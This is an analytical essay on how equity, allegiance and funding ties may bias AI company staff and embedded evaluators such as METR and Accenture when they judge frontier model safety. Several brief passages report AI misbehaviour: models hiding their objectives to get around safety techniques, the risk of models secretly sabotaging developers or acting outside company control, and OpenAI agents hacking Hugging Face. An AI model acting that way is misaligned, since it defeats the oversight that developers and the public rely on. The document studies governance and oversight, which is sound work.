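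Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa, in the main analysis, a score combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were, most of which fit the public data about equally well, the figure ranged from 1.1, or almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

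The team also looked at informal Slack polls in which employees used emoji to rate how much the best internal model sped up their work. The average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the computers to run it.

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in the pace of progress by October. Suppose the pace went from 1 to 2. Without AI's share of the increase, it would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. It could then be true both that the pace had doubled and that AI had not yet doubled it.

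#### What readers could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR identified the conclusions that depended on redacted evidence and said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

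Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to its competitors. But the same reason could justify hiding evidence that embarrassed the company, and readers can't tell which kind of evidence is being withheld. One solution is to show the evidence to someone who does not have to publish it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

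Mowshowitz also points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People outside Anthropic underestimated the acceleration too, so the cautious wording in August is not good evidence that the company's interests shaped its judgment.

#### When Anthropic said it had met the threshold

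Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, gives this definition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had no part in the investigation and had not seen the redacted evidence.

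In early November, Anthropic told potential investors in its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An amended version on November 10 said that the company had met it. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

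In three months, Anthropic went from saying that research had not yet doubled in speed to saying that the threshold had been met. In the meantime, its models had improved, METR had published its review, and the company had become legally liable to investors for misleading statements in the S-1. Any of these could have influenced the change. The policy also allows the company to count progress it expects but has not yet made, so its view of current models may hardly have changed.

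### What other companies have let outsiders see

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least six reviews or assessments of Anthropic alone. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that a model might secretly work against its users or developers. METR (2026) later reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6.

OpenAI has also given METR access to models before releasing them. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about its testing, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR (2025) also evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November. These evaluations tested what the models could do. Unlike METR's review of Anthropic's survey, they did not examine how the company's employees reached their own verdicts.

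METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, comes closest to a comparison across companies. It covered the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might operate outside the companies' control. Apart from a few exceptions noted in the report, the companies did not redact anything important to METR's conclusions.

Most of the published evidence therefore concerns the company that has allowed the most review. If two companies run equally flawed surveys and only one shows its survey to an outsider, the public will learn about one flawed survey, and the more open company will look worse. The faults METR found at Anthropic do not show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind judges its models better or worse.

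### METR's terms and its ties to Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees received equipment and office space from Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

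Anthropic also gave up its veto over what METR publishes, as Syzov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are better than the earlier ones. On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was written under the old terms. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions. METR started the November assessment in August, before the announcement. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it described in October.

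METR does not accept money from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models for research. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is a payment in kind because access to models is the companies' main product. METR could not easily pay for it, and Anthropic could stop providing it.

Some of METR's other funding also comes indirectly from people with a stake in Anthropic. It recently received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, had funded that program. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would reach METR but admits having no proof. A former chief executive of Coefficient Giving now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

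METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social connections to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. These social ties could affect judgment more than the brief chats in the E-Settle experiments did.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. METR also has only about 35 employees to examine a company with thousands.

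Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto. Later, just before Anthropic went public, METR also published the finding that the company may have crossed its threshold earlier than it said. This suggests that METR is willing to publish unwelcome findings, but it does not fully answer the objection, because in both of its 2026 reviews of automated research METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The risk may really have been low, or METR and Anthropic may share assumptions that an evaluator from another background would question. METR's access also still depends on Anthropic.

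### Paying Accenture

Anthropic pays another of its evaluators directly. In September 2026, it chose the consulting firm Accenture to test its newest models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

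Accenture and Anthropic do other business together. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so it could lose sales if it found that a leading model was unsafe. An accounting firm that sells consulting to the companies it audits is in a similar position.

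The fee may not matter much to Accenture as a whole. Even if the firm received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, $200 million a year would be less than 0.3 percent of its revenue, which was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. But Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which leads the work, could depend on Anthropic far more.

Anthropic agrees that this is not the best arrangement. It said that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source existed yet. Gujarat's reform combined a shared pool with random assignment of auditors. A pool alone would still let AI companies choose lenient evaluators.

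In October, Anthropic said that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets this standard depends on whether the standard applies to the whole firm or only to its evaluators.

### A standard for independence and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Under the standard, evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, and the company they are evaluating must not control them. The forum has also called for companies to use embedded evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

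The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members fit that description. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how staff move between AI companies, charities and evaluators, and how people who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to assess oil companies if it had similar ties to BP and Shell.

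He also criticized METR using the test in its own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning all the details. Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some donors had moved their stakes into charitable funds and that former employees had sold their shares. He thought this wasn't enough, because the public also has to be able to see that evaluators are independent. That is a fair argument about trust, but ties alone don't show that any particular evaluation was wrong.

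Some people involved in the forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to the AEF-1 standard, which he then examined in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The standard's checklist asks whether evaluation staff also currently work for the company or a direct competitor. It does not specifically ask about a job that ended last month or one that an evaluator hopes to get next month. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

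An evaluator who hopes to join a company has a reason to please it, and one of the evaluators in METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Readers could find out about the talks only because METR went further than the checklist required and revealed them in the disclosures it published with the assessment.

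A conflict of interest could also make an evaluator too harsh. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI's models. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

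The main American heart associations have a stricter rule for writing treatment guidelines. An expert with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations affected. An AI evaluation team could similarly let someone with a conflict of interest explain the technical evidence but not write the conclusion. The team would need enough experts without conflicts, who may be hard to find because so many people in the field have worked for the same few companies.

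The standard also can't stop a company from rewarding a friendly evaluator with future access. Public complaints about lost access may discourage this, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason not to complain.

### Audits required by law

These arrangements all depend on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but companies can abandon a pledge more easily than a legal duty.

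An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A legal requirement addresses Gyges's complaint that a company can end the evaluation. But the conflict of interest would remain if developers chose and paid their own auditors, as listed companies do. Auditors could fairly easily verify that a company ran the tests it promised, but it would be harder to verify that its model is safe.

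### Employees who object

Some employees have criticized their companies despite having a lot to lose. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported the resignation in its newsletter. It also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk.

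David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Some employees who had not resigned also had doubts. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

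These cases show that financial stakes do not silence everyone, but they can't show how many employees stayed quiet, or how many sincerely came to see the models as safer than they would have without a stake. Employees who leave can usually keep shares that have already vested, so leaving does not always mean giving up shares.

Tying employees' equity to a promise not to criticize their company suppresses criticism without changing anyone's judgment. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign such an agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

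Resignations can also change who judges the next model. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged employees who care about safety to leave the frontier companies. Suppose 4 of 16 people in a survey think a model is too dangerous to release, and three of those four resign. If the company replaces them with people who think the model is safe, the next survey will have one objector instead of four, even though nobody has changed their mind.

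## How far the findings carry over to AI company employees

None of the experiments on litigants, auditors and advisers involved people who judge the safety of AI models. How far the findings apply to such people depends on how much the jobs have in common.

### Features the jobs share

An employee who tests their own company's model works for one side, even if the company wants an impartial answer. The forensic experts leaned toward their supposed client although their job was to be neutral. We therefore expect employees to judge their company's model more leniently than the same model from a competitor. This inference is fairly strong because the effect has appeared in several professions. The size of the effect is much harder to predict, since it ranged from large to almost nothing depending on the question.

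An employee's job doesn't always put them on the company's side, though. Some are employed to make a model misbehave before customers get it. They may take pride in finding faults, and their role could bias them toward calling a model dangerous.

The inference is strongest where standards are vague because, as the experiments with commissions suggested, vagueness makes it easier to justify the answer that pays. Nobody has an agreed measure of whether a frontier model is safe, and the existing measures may be getting worse. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". We should expect little bias in a test score that anyone can recompute,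 and much more in judgments about what the scores mean.

Feedback for AI company employees is also slow or missing. Google's traders learned every quarter whether they had been right, and the optimism in their prices disappeared within about two years. Suppose an AI company releases ten models, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of them does, and employees who called all ten safe will then seem to have been right. Smaller accidents provide some feedback. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, mentions hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and thinks Anthropic avoided anything as severe partly through luck. The inference from Google's traders to AI company employees is only moderately strong, because Google's prices may have improved without individual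 traders becoming less biased.

Employees who judge a model's safety do not know most of the people an unsafe model might harm. That could make it easier for them to be lenient, but the earlier experiments did not test this, so the similarity deserves little weight.

Loyalty to colleagues is a more plausible cause. An employee who argues against a release may be asking friends to give up months of work and some of their wealth. At Google, friends of the people working on a project were more optimistic about it. The experiments on clients did not involve people who had worked together for years, so we can predict the direction of the effect but not its size.

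#### Whom the companies hire

Companies can also end up with staff who share their premises by hiring people who already hold them, as may have happened with the Canadian advisers who believed in expensive funds. The inference that hiring has this effect at AI companies is strong, but the effect may differ between companies.

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview. In Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. If candidates answer honestly, the interview should favor people who are less influenced by equity. But the right answer is easy to guess, and Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* reports that some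 candidates pay more than $4,000 for private coaching.

Even if applicants answer honestly about their financial motives, an AI company's staff are still selected by belief. A person who thinks nobody should build the kind of models the company makes is unlikely to apply, however little they care about money. Those who do apply mostly accept that a careful company should build them, and that belief makes it easier to approve the next release.

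### Features that differ

Unlike auditors who approve bad accounts, AI employees and their families could die if their work led to a catastrophe. This gives employees a selfish reason for caution, but it can be too weak to outweigh their financial stake. Suppose an employee owns $5 million in shares, and delaying a model would cut their value by $1 million. Suppose also that the employee would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying, and the same to protect each of three relatives. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of human extinction is worth $400,000 to this employee, who would selfishly prefer to release the model unless the risk exceeded 2.5 percent. For the world, a 1 percent risk of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths.

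The calculation assumes the employee knows the risk. Personal exposure gives people a reason to estimate it correctly, but the Canadian advisers still bought expensive funds and the mortgage managers still bought houses near the peak. Exposure can even make the truth harder to face. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he couldn't accept that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. His account is about attachment to his work, so paying him differently might not have helped.

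#### People who joined because they feared AI

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. That background pushes toward caution, but the company now has more than 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

Self-selection also makes bias harder to see. Suppose outside researchers put the risk of a catastrophe at 10 percent on average, and people who join an AI company would have put it at 25 percent if they had never joined. If working there lowers their estimate to 18 percent, it is still 8 points higher than the outsiders' average, even though the job has lowered it by 7 points. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that many employees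 at the two companies fear unreleased models are too dangerous. Employees therefore don't all believe the models are safe, but the worried ones might have been more worried if they had worked elsewhere.

#### Companies that warn about their own products

Audit clients rarely say that their accounts might be false, but Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic accident. Warnings like these could make it easier for employees to raise concerns. They could also make a risky release feel more acceptable, since people in the disclosure experiments judged misleading advice less unethical if a warning came first.

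The S-1 is weak evidence of candor, because a company that has disclosed a risk is harder to sue for hiding it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the filing too reassuring and accused Anthropic of playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. It is therefore unclear whether the filing's warnings count for or against Anthropic's candor.

#### More money and fewer penalties

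Anthropic employees can have far more money at stake than an auditor's share of a single client's fee. The company advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for some software engineers, and equity can be worth far more. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and fell closer to $1 trillion by late November. An employee whose shares were worth $10 million on the first day would have lost about $4 million in little more than a week.

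Bias seems to depend less on the size of the stake than the simple model of convenient belief implies. Physicians responded to payments of $20 or less almost as much as to payments in general, and multiplying the stakes by 100 in the urn experiment did not clearly change the effect of seeing the commission first. Equity on this scale probably increases bias, but not in proportion to its value, though no experiment has tested stakes this large. It may do more to keep people quiet about problems they have already noticed than to bias their judgment.

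An auditor who signs false accounts can lose a license or be sued. AI safety testers have no license to lose, and courts have no settled standard for their work. This also encourages leniency, though mainly by making deliberate misconduct less risky. The lack of an established profession may affect unconscious bias too. Disclosing conflicts of interest made practicing financial and medical advisers less biased, apparently by reminding them of their duty to clients, and AI safety testers have no long-established professional code to be reminded of.

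### Which answer pays

A seller's agent gains from a high valuation and a buyer's agent from a low one, so an experimenter knows which direction of bias to look for. But for AI company employees who hold shares, it is often unclear which answer would raise the value of their shares.

| Question | How "yes" could raise the share price | How "yes" could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do a researcher's job? | Customers expect a more useful product | The company may need costly safeguards or a delay |
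| Is AI speeding up the company's own research? | Investors expect it to outpace competitors | Governments may demand a slowdown |
| Is the model safe to release? | Sales begin sooner | An accident could bring lawsuits and lost customers |
| Could AI cause human extinction? | The technology looks powerful | Governments may restrict it |

According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's S-1 is using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it can't do this. But the company's safety policy treats the resulting acceleration in AI development as a warning sign.

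Suppose the finding that a model can speed up research adds 10 percent to the company's value but also triggers safeguards. If the safeguards cost 6 percent of the company's value, employees with shares gain by finding that the model has reached the threshold. If the safeguards cost 15 percent, they gain by finding that it hasn't. The same employees could therefore be biased in either direction about the same model, depending on what the safeguards cost.

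Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger of AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes several versions of this theory, in which companies want to make their products look powerful, distract people from present harms or persuade governments to shut out smaller competitors. He replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Many company leaders also gave these warnings before they had companies.

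A stake can't cause a belief that came before it, so the timing is good evidence that the leaders' general fear of AI is sincere. It doesn't show that their judgment of a particular model is unbiased, since a person can believe that AI might kill everyone and still be too confident in the safeguards on the model their company is about to sell. Google's employees were most optimistic about the outcomes they had most control over. If AI employees are similar, their bias should be strongest on their own company's models and safeguards, where their equity gives them the clearest incentive to conclude that a model is powerful but safe enough.

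### Other explanations for Anthropic's survey and wording

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees had faults that made its model look less worrying, which is what we would expect from financial bias. But the survey asked whether the model could replace a researcher, and an employee who only wanted the shares to rise might well have said yes. A badly designed survey can also err in that direction by accident. People who expect a certain result tend to recheck the answers that surprise them, whether or not they own shares.

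The August claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research looks more like commercial or legal caution than sincere bias. If Anthropic's staff had convinced themselves that the company was well below a doubling, the claim should have been worded as confidently in the private version of the risk report as in the public one, and it was not. Honest error may also have contributed, since outsiders underestimated the acceleration too.

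An experiment could test for allegiance directly. Employees of two AI companies would read the same files on two models, one from each company, and estimate the risk of releasing each one. If each group put the risk from its own company's model at 2 percent and from the other's at 4 percent, one model being safer could not explain the difference. Repeating this with employees who own no shares would help separate allegiance from money. However, the companies would probably refuse to share the confidential files this requires with a competitor's staff.

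### Paying evaluators in cash

One proposed remedy is to pay the people who evaluate risk in cash instead of equity. AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in shares, including these evaluators. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so an employee who recommends stopping may lose a lot of money. The argument is that cash would remove this conflict of interest without lowering their pay.

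Cost is a weak objection to paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares. If a company gives 1,000 technical employees $600,000 each in shares every year, replacing those shares with cash would cost $600 million a year for all of them, but only $30 million for 50 risk evaluators. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

It is harder to decide who counts as an evaluator. The people who run the tests are easy to identify, but executives decide what the results mean, and at Anthropic some of those executives are founders with very large stakes. If a company paid cash instead of equity only to its testers, people with a financial conflict would still make the final decision. A special pay scheme would also make it harder for employees to move in and out of safety work.

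One objection is that equity makes a warning more credible, because colleagues may listen to someone who argues for stopping even though they would both lose a lot of money. But the more money employees stand to lose by giving a warning, the less often they will give one.

| | Evaluators with equity | Evaluators paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms about dangerous models | 40 | 80 |
| Alarms about safe models | 2 | 10 |
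| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 89% |
| Dangerous models they miss | 60 | 20 |

In this invented example, alarms from evaluators with equity are a little more reliable, but those evaluators miss three times as many dangerous models as evaluators without it. Equity is better only if the company would otherwise ignore most of the alarms. If a company listens only to people who lose money by speaking, that is a more serious problem than how it pays its evaluators.

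Outsiders can't easily tell which statements help a company's share price, so they may find a warning more credible if it comes from someone with no shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, addressed this concern by telling Axios that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation, since he had left two months before any of his equity vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

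Some defenders of equity also argue that it makes evaluators feel like ordinary members of the company, so colleagues are more willing to accept bad news from them. That may be true, but the same sense of belonging could bias what the evaluators report.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about facing the conflict himself when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10 percent or more. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that in a wiser world governments would not let Anthropic or its competitors try to build superintelligence.

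He joined anyway because other companies would continue without Anthropic, and he thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm. It could study dangerous behavior in the most advanced models, share what it found and support regulation. But he was wary of counting on the company to do such things if they would seriously damage its business. He also thought his own work there could be worthwhile even if Anthropic did more harm than good overall.

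Carlsmith also listed ways the job might distort his views. The company could be an echo chamber, and he had heard complaints of groupthink and of overconfidence about how much it would prioritize safety. His salary and equity might make him reluctant to harm its business. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic and to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his equity lose its value.

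His best protection may be that he published his views before he took the job. Those writings could help him stick to his earlier judgment, as writing down a neutral figure may have done in the motorcycle case, and other people can compare his later views with them. But he declined to promise that his views would not move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something at Anthropic that justified the change. That is reasonable, but if his views later shift toward the company's position, the cause could be learning or bias, and he might not be able to tell which.

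A reader objected that someone in Carlsmith's role should make sure he wouldn't lose huge sums if he concluded that further training or release was unsafe. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real. He decided to keep the equity for the time being, partly because he could donate some of it and partly for his own and his family's security. He planned to reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

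Another Anthropic employee commented on Carlsmith's post that their equity hardly affected their decisions. They had pledged half of it to charity and could not recall ever thinking about its value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They thought their social and professional surroundings, including the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco, distorted their judgment far more.

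Another reader pointed out that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee agreed. The E-Settle agents acknowledged only a fraction of their bias, which supports the objection. Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the stake, because the owner still wants the charity to get more. But the employee may be right that surroundings matter more than money. Moore and colleagues concluded the same, though their experiment was too small to settle the question.

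Allegiance can also be too strong for a change in pay to matter. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, considered whether she should sell or give away her shares. He thought that doing so would make little difference to his conflict of interest, because he could not claim to be impartial about a company his wife helped to run, "equity or no".

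### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

A company's judgment can be biased even if its employees' judgments are not. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* makes this argument with a deliberately simplified choice between a 10 percent risk of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20 percent of the company's market share. For a company that cares only about money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, because it loses everything either way. Taking the risk costs it 10 percent of its value on average, while avoiding the risk costs about 20 percent, so it takes the risk even though almost every employee would prefer not to.

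Hiring is one way this could happen. Suppose the true risk is 10 percent, and honest people's estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 4 points. If only people who put the risk below 8 percent would take the job, about three in ten qualify, and their average estimate is 5.4 percent. Nobody has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe. This resembles the owner with five appraisers, except that the company can select for low estimates without knowing it.

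Dissent is also a coordination problem, because one employee who refuses to work on a dangerous model achieves little if the company finds a willing replacement. A company could also divide the relevant facts among teams that rarely talk, so that nobody sees the whole risk. These conditions can arise without anyone planning them, because companies that work this way by accident may be more successful.

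The argument shows only that such a company is possible. An OpenAI employee who replied to the post thought that selective hiring was "very real". People worried about extinction often refused to join, and some who did join left because they were stressed or felt sidelined. The employee guessed that the vast majority of colleagues did not take extinction seriously. Secrecy between teams seemed to explain little of this, and the employee knew of only one person who had arguably lost a job for acting on such worries. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that selection is a bigger problem than punishment, at least at OpenAI.

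Employees may also support a risky decision because they think a worse company would otherwise take the lead. Another commenter considered this at least as important as the other explanations, and found it troubling that people at so many AI companies think their own employer is the better one. They can't all be right, because not every company can be better than the average of the others. Fortune (2026) reports a similar worry from Bengio, who said that competition pushes AI companies toward seeing their own work as inherently good. He called this "motivated cognition".

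### Which remedies would transfer

Paying evaluators in cash would remove one reason for them to be lenient, and it might most help those who have noticed a problem and are afraid of what will happen if they speak up. If allegiance matters more than money, it would do little to reduce sincere bias, because an evaluator paid in cash still works for the company, has lunch with the people who built the model and passed the same culture interview. The E-Settle agents who received a flat fee were also biased.

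Having someone outside the company make the judgment deals with more of these causes. As in Gujarat, a shared fund could pay the evaluators and a third party could assign them at random. Random assignment needs a large supply of qualified people, though, and many of them have worked for the companies they would judge. Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August and planned to join METR. He is openly critical of the whole industry, but another former employee might still want old colleagues to succeed. A rule could bar people from evaluating a former employer for some years, but it would shrink the supply further.

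The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already elect a majority of the company's board, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees choose directors and don't judge models themselves, so they would probably rely on the staff's assessments.

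Independence is not enough if others can overturn the evaluator's decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). An outside evaluator would therefore need legal power to delay the release of a model, or at least the right to publish an objection before it goes on sale.

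A company could also use allegiance instead of trying to eliminate it. It could assign one team to argue for a release and another to argue against it, with equal pay and access, and let someone outside the company decide. Both teams would probably come to believe their own side, as the debaters did, but each would look hard for evidence the other had discounted. If the chief executive decided instead, the decision-maker would still have a stake in the outcome.
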